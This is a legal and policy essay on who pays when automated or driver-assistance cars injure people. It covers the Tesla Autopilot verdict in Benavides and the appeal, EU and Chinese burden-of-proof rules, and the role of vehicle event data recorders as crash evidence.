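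The first design theory concerned where drivers could use Autopilot. Tesla's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers switch it on almost anywhere, including Card Sound Road. Tesla had defined an operational design domain but left drivers to stay within it. After an earlier fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It wrote to six carmakers, including Tesla, which did not respond. The claimants also pointed to Cadillac's Super Cruise, which already used geofencing to limit the system to roads its maker had approved.

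Tesla replied that over 70 models on sale in 2019 had driver assistance and only the Cadillac used geofencing. The Cadillac's Super Cruise was a hands-free system built around maps, whereas Autopilot required hands on the wheel and followed lane markings with cameras. Tesla also argued that restricting Autopilot to certain roads would have deprived drivers of its safety benefits on others. This is a serious argument about whether geofencing was an industry standard, but it does less to explain why Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads where its own manual told them not to.

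The second theory was that the car did too little to make sure its driver was watching the road. It relied on detecting hands on the steering wheel. A driver who ignored repeated warnings received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot, but he could restore it by shifting into park and then back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, and often restored Autopilot this way. On the final drive he had already received one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Alan Moore, one of the claimants' experts, thought that suspending Autopilot for a week after three forced disengagements would have prevented the crash.

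Tesla answered that only four cars at the time used cameras to monitor the driver, and that McGee's hands had been on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, so Tesla argued that he was reckless rather than complacent and that better monitoring would have changed nothing.

The claimants also argued that the car should have braked for the obstacles it had detected. Tesla said the detection came from a "shadow mode", which gathered data for future features and had no connection to the brakes. It also said that emergency braking in 2019 responded to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have produced too many false alarms.

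Tesla's expert had tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from the same model year to show that none of them would have avoided the crash. Judge Bloom excluded the first set of tests, in which the cars approached the back of a target at 25 mph in daylight, because they were too unlike the crash. She allowed the night-time tests at about 60 mph, although the cars' driver-assistance systems were off. The jury could decide how much that mattered, since the two sides disagreed about whether McGee had overridden his car's systems.

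### The warnings nobody read

The ruling on warnings may matter to any firm that relies on a manual to keep its users attentive. Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking, but Judge Bloom thought the relevant question was whether people knew it was dangerous to rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. Tesla's publicity made that danger less obvious. Elon Musk, its chief executive, had said that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought that the car could drive itself.

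Messages on the car's display told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Under Florida law these were closer to instructions than warnings, because they did not mention that ignoring them could kill someone. The manual explained that danger at length, but McGee had not read it. Normally that would have ended the claim based on the manual, since better wording cannot help someone who never opens it. There is an exception if the manufacturer is to blame for the warning going unread, and one of the claimants' experts said that Tesla's electronic manual was hard to access. The judge left that issue to the jury.

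She rejected Tesla's claim that McGee was indisputably the only cause of the crash. The experts had given a reasonable basis for thinking that a different design would have made him pay more attention, even though no design could have guaranteed that he would leave his phone on the floor. The claimants did not have to rule out every other possibility.

### The verdict and the sums

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which $70 million was for Angulo and the remaining $59 million was for Benavides' side of the case. Tesla owed only its own share:

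- 33% of $59 million is about $19.5 million.
- 33% of $70 million is $23.1 million.
- Together these come to about $42.6 million.
- Punitive damages of $200 million bring the total to about $243 million.

McGee's share was the other 67%, about $86 million. He was not a defendant at the trial because he had already settled with both claimants for an undisclosed sum. Tesla does not have to pay any difference between that sum and his share.

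Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of the $242 million verdict against Tesla. They punish the company and do not depend on the victims' losses as compensation does. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence for them, a higher standard than "more likely than not". In a case against a carmaker, the evidence must show a disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points to Tesla's history of crashes, its exaggeration of what Autopilot could do, and suggestions at trial that it had deleted crash data.

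According to the same post, most of the people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. If McGee had been the plaintiff, a finding that he was 67% at fault would have left him with nothing in most states. Because Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, his fault affected their claim only in that they could not collect his share of the damages from Tesla.

In a statement, Tesla called the verdict "wrong" (Michigan Public, 2025). It had turned down a $60 million settlement, about a quarter of what the jury awarded (Fortune, 2025).

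### How people blame humans and machines

Psychologists had studied this kind of split before the case came to trial. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated counterparts when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A main driver and a second driver shared control of each car, and the researchers varied which was human, which was a machine, and who made an error. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both did, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers worried that juries would be too lenient towards the makers of cars that share control with a human, and suggested that federal rules might regulate the cars' safety better.

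Later work found a different pattern when nobody shares the driving. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared automated cars with human drivers who made mistakes. The difficulty of the situation affected how much people blamed either, but they blamed the automated car more regardless. The two results are compatible, since people may judge a machine harshly on its own but leniently when there is also a careless human to blame.

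The *Benavides* jury put most of the responsibility on the human, but assigning a third of the blame to the company and awarding $200 million in punitive damages hardly looks lenient. The experiments are also a weak guide to what a real jury will do, because their participants read a short description of a crash, while jurors hear about a company's conduct over several years.

### The appeal

Tesla asked for a judgment in its favour, a new trial or a smaller award. Judge Bloom refused in February 2026, saying that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla then appealed (No. 26-10858) to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

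In its post-trial motion, Tesla argued that the car met or exceeded the standards of 2019, that no car then on sale would have avoided the crash, and that McGee alone caused it. It also objected to the jury hearing about its handling of the crash data, Musk's predictions, and other accidents that it considered too different. Tesla argued that it should get a new trial on all of the claimants' theories if any one of them lacked enough evidence.

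Several outside groups filed briefs on Tesla's side in July 2026. The Chamber and its allies object to a duty to adopt features that are not yet standard in the industry. NetChoice, a trade group that joined their brief, says the award judges a 2019 car by today's standards. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish, particularly since the jury blamed the driver most. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the judgment reversed or, failing that, a smaller punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

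The claimants argued in the trial court that a manufacturer has to guard against carelessness it can foresee. Tesla had known since 2016 that drivers were misusing Autopilot. The claimants said Tesla could have restricted the feature but chose to keep collecting data from its customers instead. Their lawyer, Adam Boumel, said after the February ruling that Tesla had put Autopilot on the road "before it was ready and before it was safe."

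The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of liability. In *Tesla v. Banner*, in February 2025, a Florida appeals court refused to allow a punitive claim over another Autopilot crash because it found the system was state of the art and met industry and regulatory standards. Judge Bloom distinguished that case, saying it had come at an earlier stage and lacked the evidence she had seen about Tesla's knowledge of the danger and its ability to fix it. Tesla argues that the two records are essentially the same and that a federal court applying Florida law must therefore reach the same result.

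There is also a dispute over arithmetic. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. The $200 million award is only about 1.6 times the full $129 million, but it is 4.7 times Tesla's share. Tesla and the three states say that its share is the right measure. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio here. If the compensatory damages stand, the possible results look like this:

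| Result on appeal | Punitive damages | Total Tesla would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Award stands | $200 million | About $243 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | About $128 million | About $170 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | About $43 million | About $85 million |
| No punitive damages | None | About $43 million |

Tesla also wants the compensatory damages cut to no more than $69 million before fault is divided, which would make its share about $23 million.

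### What the case means for driverless cars

*Benavides* is only indirect precedent for a crash like the pedestrian's. Jury verdicts and trial judges' rulings do not bind other courts, though the rulings can persuade other judges. A decision by the Eleventh Circuit would carry more weight, but Florida's state courts would still have final authority over Florida law.

The facts of *Benavides* also differ greatly from those of a robotaxi crash. The claimants mainly argued that Autopilot encouraged a human driver to stop paying attention and then failed to check whether he was watching the road. They did not have to prove that it drove badly by the standards of a system that drives alone. Driver monitoring is irrelevant in a car with no driver. The argument about the operational design domain applies better to robotaxis, since a firm that let them run in fog they could not handle would face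 much the same criticism. But if the car was operating in conditions it was designed for and braked late, the pedestrian has to show that the driving software itself was defective, and *Benavides* is of little help to her there.

A manufacturer of driverless cars is exposed to a larger share of the damages. McGee, as the driver, bore 67% of the responsibility. Without a human driver, only the manufacturer, the other firms involved and the victim may be left to bear that share. On the same damages, a manufacturer that was solely responsible would owe the full $129 million in compensation instead of $42.6 million.

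### Why there are so few precedents

Most of these cases never reach a verdict. The Marquette post, written before the trial, describes an earlier trial that Tesla won, over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver had been drinking. Another case involved a driver named Huang, who hit a concrete barrier while playing a game on his phone. It settled just before trial.

Tesla has kept settling lawsuits since *Benavides*. In June 2026 it settled the Arizona case over a pedestrian killed in 2023 by a car using Full Self-Driving. In September it settled a case over a February 2023 crash in California, avoiding a jury trial over Musk's marketing claims (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). A Model S on Autopilot, travelling at about 70 mph, had hit a fire engine parked across the motorway, killing the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez,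 and badly injuring his brother. The terms of the settlement are confidential, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*).

Settling can be sensible for a victim, because the money comes sooner and there is no appeal to lose. The Benavides family won at trial, but the appeal was still under way more than seven years after the crash. When a case settles, though, no jury decides whether the design was defective, and later claimants have to pay experts to argue the same points again. The cases that reach a verdict are also a skewed sample, because a company has good reason to settle the ones it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win.

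Judges often rule on important questions before trial, and other claimants can cite those rulings even if the case settles. In the fire engine case, which settled before a jury heard it, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed a claim that Tesla concealed information but allowed one for fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. He found the name "Autopilot" itself misleading and held that Musk's public statements could support a legal claim.

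## Moving the burden of proof to the manufacturer

The claimants in *Benavides* had losses large enough to justify paying for experts, but most crash victims do not. A legislature can help them without changing what counts as a defect, either by reducing what they have to prove or by making the manufacturer disprove it.

The table shows four ways to do this, roughly from weakest to strongest, as they would apply to the pedestrian in the hypothetical crash.

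| Device | What she must establish | Who loses if the evidence stays evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Inference from the accident | The crash was of a kind that usually points to carelessness or a defect | She does, though the accident itself counts as evidence |
| Duty to disclose evidence | Her claim is plausible | She does, though she has more evidence to use |
| Rebuttable presumption | The facts that trigger the presumption | The manufacturer |
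| Full reversal | The car injured her while the system was driving | The manufacturer |

### Inferring a defect from the crash

In 1863 a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a passer-by, and an English court let him recover damages without showing what the workers had done wrong. Barrels rarely fall out of warehouses unless somebody is careless, so the accident itself was evidence of negligence. Lawyers call this inference *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the United States, a jury may draw it if that kind of accident seldom happens without negligence and the defendant controlled whatever caused it.

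The American malfunction doctrine applies similar reasoning to defective products. The claimant does not have to identify the defect if the product failed in a way that ordinarily indicates a defect and she can rule out other likely causes, such as misuse or a bad repair. The doctrine can apply to software. In 2013 a federal judge in California let a jury hear a claim that a Toyota Camry had accelerated by itself, although the claimant's experts had not found the error in the code.

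Neither rule would help the pedestrian much. She stepped into the road at night, and in the earlier example a careful human driver would have hit her harder than the car did. A crash like that can happen without any defect, whereas a jury could easily infer one if the car had mounted the pavement and hit her there. She would also have to rule out a mistake by the repairer who refitted the windscreen, since a misaligned camera could explain the late braking just as well as bad software could.

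### Opening the manufacturer's files

When a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, the manufacturer probably knows when the system first detected her, what it classified her as and when it braked, because the car recorded some or all of this. A duty to disclose gives her access to that information.

American claimants already have a strong version of this device in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses. Many European courts have traditionally given claimants much less access to the other side's evidence.

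Disclosure could let a claimant prove that the car took 1.2 seconds to react, instead of only saying that it "braked too late." She would still have to show that a 1.2-second reaction time was a defect. If the manufacturer discloses millions of sensor readings, she may need an expert to interpret them, so disclosure alone does not make a small claim affordable.

### Presuming a defect, or reversing the burden

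Suppose the two sides' experts disagree about whether anyone could have built a system that reacted in half a second, and the court finds them equally convincing. Under the ordinary rule the pedestrian gets nothing, but she gets her $1 million if a presumption applies or the law reverses the burden.

A presumption applies only if the claimant proves particular facts, such as the car's failure to meet a safety standard. Under a full reversal of the burden, she only has to show that the system was driving and that the car injured her, and the manufacturer must then prove that its product was not at fault. Japan already reverses the burden for people and firms that operate vehicles, though not for manufacturers.

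Some American presumptions are weaker than this. They require the defendant to produce some evidence, but once the defendant does so, the claimant carries the burden again.

### How the European directive works

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) combines disclosure with presumptions. It replaces the 1985 product liability rules and treats software as a product. Under Article 10, the claimant must still first prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

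If the crash happened in an EU country, the pedestrian would begin by asking the court to order disclosure under Article 9. She must present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. A police report and a witness who saw her in the road well before the impact might be enough. The manufacturer would then have to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, but only what is necessary and proportionate. If the cost is reasonable, the court can also order the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, such as a timeline of the last five seconds instead of raw sensor files.

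The manufacturer has the same right, and could ask for her phone records if it showed that it needed them for its defence. The right applies only once she has gone to court, so unless national law gives her earlier access, she must decide whether to sue before seeing the data.

The court must presume that the car was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
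- The pedestrian shows that the car did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the kind of harm she suffered.
- She shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

Driving through a red light in clear weather might be an obvious malfunction, but late braking at night probably is not, particularly when a careful human would have taken 1.5 seconds. The safety-requirement route depends on how precise the vehicle rules are. A rule requiring the car to detect a pedestrian at 25 metres in the dark would help her a great deal, while a general duty to drive safely would leave both sides arguing over its meaning.

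A separate presumption covers causation. If the claimant has established a defect and her injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. Being hit by the car is a typical result of late braking, so a manufacturer that refuses to hand over its logs could face a presumed defect and, probably, presumed causation.

### When the software is too complicated

The provision on technical complexity may be the most useful one for victims of automated cars. Under Article 10(4), the court must presume a defect, causation or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that a defect or a causal link is likely. This could apply when the manufacturer has disclosed everything and the logs show that the software changed its classification of the pedestrian three times, but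 neither side's expert can explain why.

The text does not define "likely", and the presumption's effect will depend on the country. Irish courts already decide civil cases on whether something is more likely than not. If "likely" means the same thing, the presumption adds little for an Irish claimant. German courts usually require a much higher standard of proof for disputed facts, so the presumption could make a large difference there.

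Courts will also have to decide when a difficulty becomes "excessive". A manufacturer might argue that the claimant could have paid an expert €50,000 to answer the question. That would be reasonable in a $1 million claim, but not in a claim for a broken wrist.

### How the manufacturer can answer

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose its data show that the pedestrian came out from behind a van only 12 metres ahead. The car needed about 14 metres to stop once the brakes were on, so even a system that reacted instantly could not have stopped in time. The pedestrian might still argue that a system that reacted faster would have hit her at a lower speed.

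The manufacturer could also argue that a 1.2-second delay was as good as the public was entitled to expect. Under Article 7 of the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one is on the market or comes out later. A rival's half-second system is therefore useful evidence for the claimant, but not enough on its own to win the case. The presumptions change who must prove a defect, but they do not settle how well an automated car has to drive.

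On some points the manufacturer carries the burden from the start, which is close to a full reversal. Under Article 11 of the directive, the manufacturer must show that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market, whereas an American claimant normally has to prove that it did. This defence fails if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control, so a carmaker could not escape liability by proving that the car had no defect before such an update.

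The manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The relevant time includes the whole period in which the manufacturer controlled the product. For a car that receives updates, this test is stricter than Florida's, which is based on the state of the art when the product was made.

EU countries cannot fully reverse the burden of proof for these claims, because Article 3 of the directive forbids them to make its rules stricter or more lenient unless it provides otherwise. They can keep separate grounds of liability, such as a vehicle keeper's strict liability for road accidents.

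### Which cars and which countries

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, under a correction published in May 2026. At the start of December, the old rules still covered every automated car on European roads, and they include no EU-wide disclosure duty or presumptions of this kind. Courts will have to apply both sets of rules for years, depending on when each car reached the market.

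Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Three had finished by the summer, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's survey. Hungary's parliament adopted its law in December 2025, Lithuania's followed in June 2026, and Croatia completed the process in July. Twelve more had draft legislation:

- Belgium, Cyprus, the Czech Republic and Denmark
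- Finland, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands
- Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden

That left twelve with neither. Northern Ireland is outside the EU but must meet the same deadline, according to the law firm CMS's *Transposition Time*, so a claimant in Belfast might be able to rely on presumptions that are unavailable in London.

If a country misses the deadline, an injured pedestrian there cannot simply rely on Article 10 against a carmaker, because an EU directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties. National judges must interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law.

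### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The product liability rules do little to help someone prove that a fleet operator was careless. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and courts would have presumed that a firm that refused had broken its duty of care. If a claimant proved a firm's fault, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault led to what the AI system did or failed to do.

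Suppose the developer had told the fleet operator not to use the car on unlit streets, but the operator sent it there anyway. The pedestrian could prove fairly easily that the operator was careless, but it would be harder to prove that this led to the late braking, because the car might have braked just as late on a lit street. If the proposal had become law and covered this kind of vehicle, the operator might have had to prove that the lighting made no difference to the braking. The pedestrian would still have had to show that the late braking injured her.

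The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a renewed argument in the European Parliament in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

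Van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. The 2024 directive already treats software much as it treats chargers, so for automated cars the comparison justifies less new law than she suggested. The case for reviving the proposal is stronger for careless operators and kinds of harm that product liability does not cover. Kokalari's reply is also incomplete, because the AI Act sets duties and penalties for firms but does not give an injured person a general claim for compensation. The parliamentary debate was mostly about AI models and changed no law.

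### China's draft traffic law

China has proposed putting a burden of proof on manufacturers in its first national traffic rules for automated driving. The rules form a chapter of the *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*, which the government submitted to the national legislature in August 2026.

| Article | What it would do |
|---|---|
| 95 | Define automated vehicles and driver assistance, and apply the ordinary rules whenever the automated system is off |
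| 96 | Require a test of compliance with traffic rules, and make manufacturers and importers prevent use outside the operational design domain |
| 97 | Make the manufacturer or importer answer for traffic violations in automated mode |
| 98 | Let police retrieve vehicle data after a crash, and make manufacturers and importers cooperate |
| 99 | Require liability insurance, with details left to the central government, and encourage extra commercial cover |
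| 100 | Set data protection duties, and make manufacturers give police the data they need |
| 101 | Let authorities suspend or ban systems that endanger road safety |
| 102 | Require training for owners and truthful descriptions of what the system can do |
| 103 | Leave the detailed rules on testing and violations to the police ministry and other departments |

Article 96 would require a Chinese manufacturer to stop its automated driving system from switching on outside its design conditions. For automated driving, this would settle one of the main disputes in *Benavides*, where Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads that its own manual excluded. The article does not cover driver assistance, so it would not apply to a product like Autopilot or to most of the Chinese market. Level 2 driver assistance had reached 70.5% of passenger cars in China in 2026, according to figures in Xinhua's *China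 enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026), while the first Level 3 cars had only begun to use public roads in designated areas.

### Why Article 97 does not decide compensation

Under Article 97, if an automated car breaks a traffic rule while its system is active, the manufacturer or importer must "accept handling" of the violation. If the firm believes the violation had nothing to do with the system, it bears the burden of proving this from the beginning (吴, 2026, *道路交通安全法拟修订，自动驾驶汽车道路交通安全制度将写入法律*).

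News reports have sometimes presented this as the answer to who pays after an accident. In *中国拟为自动驾驶划出“法治跑道”*, 李 (2026) responds to the public's concern about who is responsible after a crash by citing the rule on violations. Xinhua cites experts who say the bill clarifies liability in different situations.

The draft itself suggests a narrower meaning. Elsewhere, it uses the phrase "accepting handling" for drivers and owners who must deal with a traffic penalty, for example after a camera has recorded them. Article 97 is about violations, and the next article, on crashes, covers only investigation. In Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law*, Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on the chapter, says the provisions do not fully address civil compensation, product liability or criminal liability.

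Compensation depends mainly on Article 91, which is in the part of the draft on ordinary crashes. The compulsory insurer pays first, up to its limit. If a motor vehicle hits a pedestrian who was not at fault, the "motor vehicle party" owes the rest. The motor vehicle party owes less if there is evidence that the pedestrian was at fault, and no more than 10% if it was not at fault itself.

This wording assumes that someone on the vehicle's side was driving well or badly, and the draft does not explain how to apply it to software. The difference could be very large. Suppose the pedestrian lost $1 million, leave the compulsory insurance aside, and assume that she was 10% to blame for crossing against the signal:

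- If the software's late braking counts as the vehicle side's fault, she might receive about $900,000.
- If only the keeper's own conduct counts, and the keeper did nothing wrong, she would receive at most $100,000.

A court could reasonably treat a violation under Article 97 as evidence of fault under Article 91, but the draft does not require it to. The draft also does not specify whether the "motor vehicle party" is the owner, the fleet operator or the manufacturer. For defect claims against the manufacturer, Article 93 provides only that the manufacturer must pay "in accordance with the law", so the existing rules on proving a defect would continue to apply.

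### Police evidence and the unfinished parts

The data provisions could help her more than the burden of proof in Article 97. In Europe she would have to sue and then ask for the manufacturer's data. Under the Chinese draft, police could collect it and, where necessary, have a qualified institution examine it. The parties would receive copies of the inspection report, and the police would issue a written finding on the causes of the crash and each party's responsibility. She might then not have to pay for an expert, but she would have only three days to ask for another examination.

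This depends on the data being complete. Zheng Fei warned that manufacturers could switch a system off or tamper with it to avoid liability, and said that the rules on storage periods and tampering needed more detail. Article 97 applies only while the system is active, so if a system switched off just before an impact, as Autopilot did in *Benavides*, a manufacturer might argue that the article did not apply. A sensible rule would also cover systems that were active in the seconds before the crash.

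Zheng also considers the handover unresolved. Article 97 does not distinguish between a Level 3 car with a person on standby and a robotaxi with an empty front seat. 李 reports that Wang Tiemin, a member of the legislature's standing committee, proposed dividing responsibility by level of automation.

The bill had its first reading on 25 August 2026, and the legislature had published it for comment by the end of that month, according to 扬子晚报's *道交法修订草案征求意见已公布，其中对自动驾驶汽车有多项规定* (2026). NPC Observer, which follows the legislature, expects it to pass after three readings (*NPCSC Session Watch*, 2026). It was neither on the agenda for the November session (法治日报, *决定十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议11月2日至6日在京举行*, 2026) nor among the laws adopted there (法治日报, *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议在京闭幕*, 2026). If it needs two more readings, it is unlikely to pass before 2027, and its wording may change.

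### Two kinds of mistake in 1,000 crashes

In these cases, courts can mistakenly leave the victim of a defective car without compensation or make a manufacturer pay when its car was not defective. Moving the burden of proof to the manufacturer makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose automated cars injure people in 1,000 crashes. A defect caused 300 of them, and something else, such as a cyclist swerving into the car's path, caused the other 700. The evidence clearly proves the defect in 120 of the 300 and clearly exonerates the manufacturer in 540 of the 700. The burden of proof decides only the remaining 340 doubtful cases, 180 caused by a defect and 160 not.

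Suppose also that disclosure correctly resolves half of the doubtful cases of each type. Suppose too that a presumption applies to two-thirds of the doubtful cases with a defect and a quarter of those without one, and that the manufacturer can never rebut it.

| Rule | Victims of a defect left unpaid | Manufacturers wrongly made to pay | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim proves everything | 180 | 0 | 180 |
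| Disclosure only | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Presumption only | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Disclosure and presumption | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Disclosure and full reversal | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Full reversal only | 0 | 160 | 160 |

Disclosure is the easiest device to defend because in this example it reduces mistakes without creating new ones. Adding a presumption to disclosure compensates 60 more victims of defects but wrongly holds manufacturers liable in 20 cases. At an average loss of $100,000, $6 million goes to people who should receive it and $2 million to people who should not. Full reversal compensates another 30 victims but adds 60 wrongful findings. Someone who thinks failing to compensate a victim is more than twice as bad as wrongly holding a company liable should still prefer full reversal. There is some basis for that view, because a company can spread a loss over thousands of cars, while the victim may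 lose her home.

The results depend heavily on how often defects cause crashes. Suppose better engineering meant that defects caused only 60 in 1,000 crashes, and the other rates stayed the same. Adding the presumption to disclosure would then help 12 victims and wrongly hold manufacturers liable in about 27 cases. A presumption that works well for immature technology could become unfair as the technology improves, unless courts also become stricter about what triggers it.

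The example also leaves out how manufacturers would respond. A manufacturer benefits from keeping poor records if doubtful cases go against the victim. Deciding those cases against the manufacturer gives it a reason to install better recorders and keep the data, which should reduce the number of doubtful cases. This seems to me the best argument for a presumption, since the manufacturer, not the pedestrian, decides what the car records.

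### Trade secrets

Manufacturers object that disclosure would expose their most valuable work. A driving system may have cost billions to develop, and a claimant's expert might work for a competitor next year. The problem is worse when the law penalizes refusal. Under the European directive, a firm that does not open its files faces a presumption that its car was defective.

The directive tries to limit the damage from disclosure. The judge must consider trade secrets when deciding how much disclosure is proportionate, and can take measures to keep them confidential during and after the case. The pedestrian's expert will often need only the record of one crash and the results of some tests, not the entire source code. A company may still prefer to keep its secrets, accept the presumption and pay her $1 million.

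The objection is stronger when the dispute is about the design. To show that a faster system was feasible, her expert may need to see what the engineers tried and rejected, which is exactly what a competitor would want to know. Confidentiality orders reduce that risk but do not remove it.

### Blaming the wrong company

The manufacturer may also have to pay for damage somebody else caused, for example if a repairer left the camera misaligned or the keeper tampered with the software. Proving that a product had no defect is difficult too, especially when the manufacturer's own engineers cannot fully explain why a neural network behaved as it did.

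A manufacturer that pays may be able to recover the money from the repairer through recourse, and it can usually work out what the repairer did more easily than the pedestrian can. Recourse is of little use if the repairer is bankrupt or the cause remains unknown, so in the example the manufacturer would still bear the loss from some of the 20 wrongful findings. A narrower trigger for the presumption would reduce the number of wrongful findings. For instance, a court could require evidence that the car behaved abnormally before it presumes that the system was defective.

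### Slower deployment

The most serious objection is that heavier liability could delay cars that save lives. The fleet in the earlier example hits seven pedestrians for every 100 that human drivers would hit, so keeping it off the road causes 93 extra collisions. Handling the seven claims better in court could not make up for that.

Whether a presumption would cause such a delay is much less certain. The manufacturer of a safe fleet has few crashes to pay for. Even if courts made it pay in all seven cases, human drivers and their insurers might have faced up to 100 claims. Manufacturers whose cars crash often would pay the most, and those cars ought to be introduced more slowly.

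Clear responsibility may even help sales. People may hesitate to let a car drive if they will get the ticket for its mistakes. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor quoted in *道路交通安全法首次大修 为自动驾驶划定安全红线* (刘, 2026), expects the Chinese rule on violations to ease buyers' worries about using automated cars.

The comparison with human drivers does not hold if juries award much more against a large company than against a motorist. Tesla's $200 million in punitive damages would pay for 200 crashes like the pedestrian's. A new firm with no safety record might reasonably fear one such award more than ordinary claims. But a cap on punitive damages would address that fear more directly than requiring every victim to prove the defect.

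## Vehicle data as evidence

A witness can testify that a robotaxi hit a pedestrian, but usually only the car's own data can show whether its software took 0.5 or 1.2 seconds to start braking.

A car holds most of its sensor data in temporary memory for only seconds before newer readings overwrite it. A trigger, such as an airbag firing, makes the car copy the latest readings into permanent memory. Someone then has to retrieve the copy, convert it into readable form and satisfy the court that nobody has altered it. Evidence can be lost at any of these stages.

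Several kinds of record may exist after a crash:

| Record | What makes the car save it | Detail | What it is best at showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US event data recorder, current rule | A sudden change in speed, or an airbag firing | 5 seconds before the crash, 2 readings a second | Speed, accelerator and brake |
| US event data recorder, phased in 2028–2031 | The same | 20 seconds, 10 readings a second | The order in which things happened |
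| Data storage system under UN Regulation 157 | A change of control, a takeover request, emergency braking or a collision | Time stamps, to the second | Who was in control |
| China's Type I recorder (figures from the draft) | A crash, or a demand for hard braking | 15 seconds before and up to 5 after | What the system detected |
| Manufacturer's own logs | Whatever the manufacturer chose | Whatever the manufacturer chose | Why the software acted as it did |

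### The event data recorder

An event data recorder is typically part of the module that controls the airbags. US law does not require one, but 99.5% of light vehicles from the 2021 model year had one that met the federal standard, according to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024). The recorder must save the car's speed, the accelerator or throttle position and whether the brake was on. Manufacturers must also sell a tool for downloading the data, so an independent expert can read the recorder without the manufacturer's help.

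Five seconds is often too short. In a study for NHTSA, Virginia Tech researchers found that the recorders missed the start of the driver's steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which a car left the road. Twenty seconds would cover what the driver did before the crash in 90% of the cases they analysed. Two readings a second can also miss a brief press of the brake.

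NHTSA responded by requiring event data recorders to store 20 seconds of pre-crash data at ten readings a second from September 2027, then postponed the change. Under NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a quarter of a manufacturer's new vehicles with recorders must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers get another year. Carmakers had warned that they might switch off recorders in models they could not redesign in time, which would have been legal because recorders are voluntary. Without that risk, the delay would look generous, since NHTSA had estimated that the upgrade would cost between $0.87 and $2.20 per vehicle.

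A bigger problem for the pedestrian in the hypothetical crash is that the recorder may save nothing. Under the US rule, it saves data when the car's speed changes by 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag or similar device fires. A 1,800 kg car that hits a 75 kg person at 31 km/h loses only about 1 km/h from the impact and less than 4 km/h from hard braking over the same 150 milliseconds. Safety groups and insurers asked NHTSA to extend the trigger to crashes with people outside the car. The UN regulation on event data recorders for cars and vans also requires data to be saved when equipment that protects pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet, activates, but this helps only if the car has such equipment.

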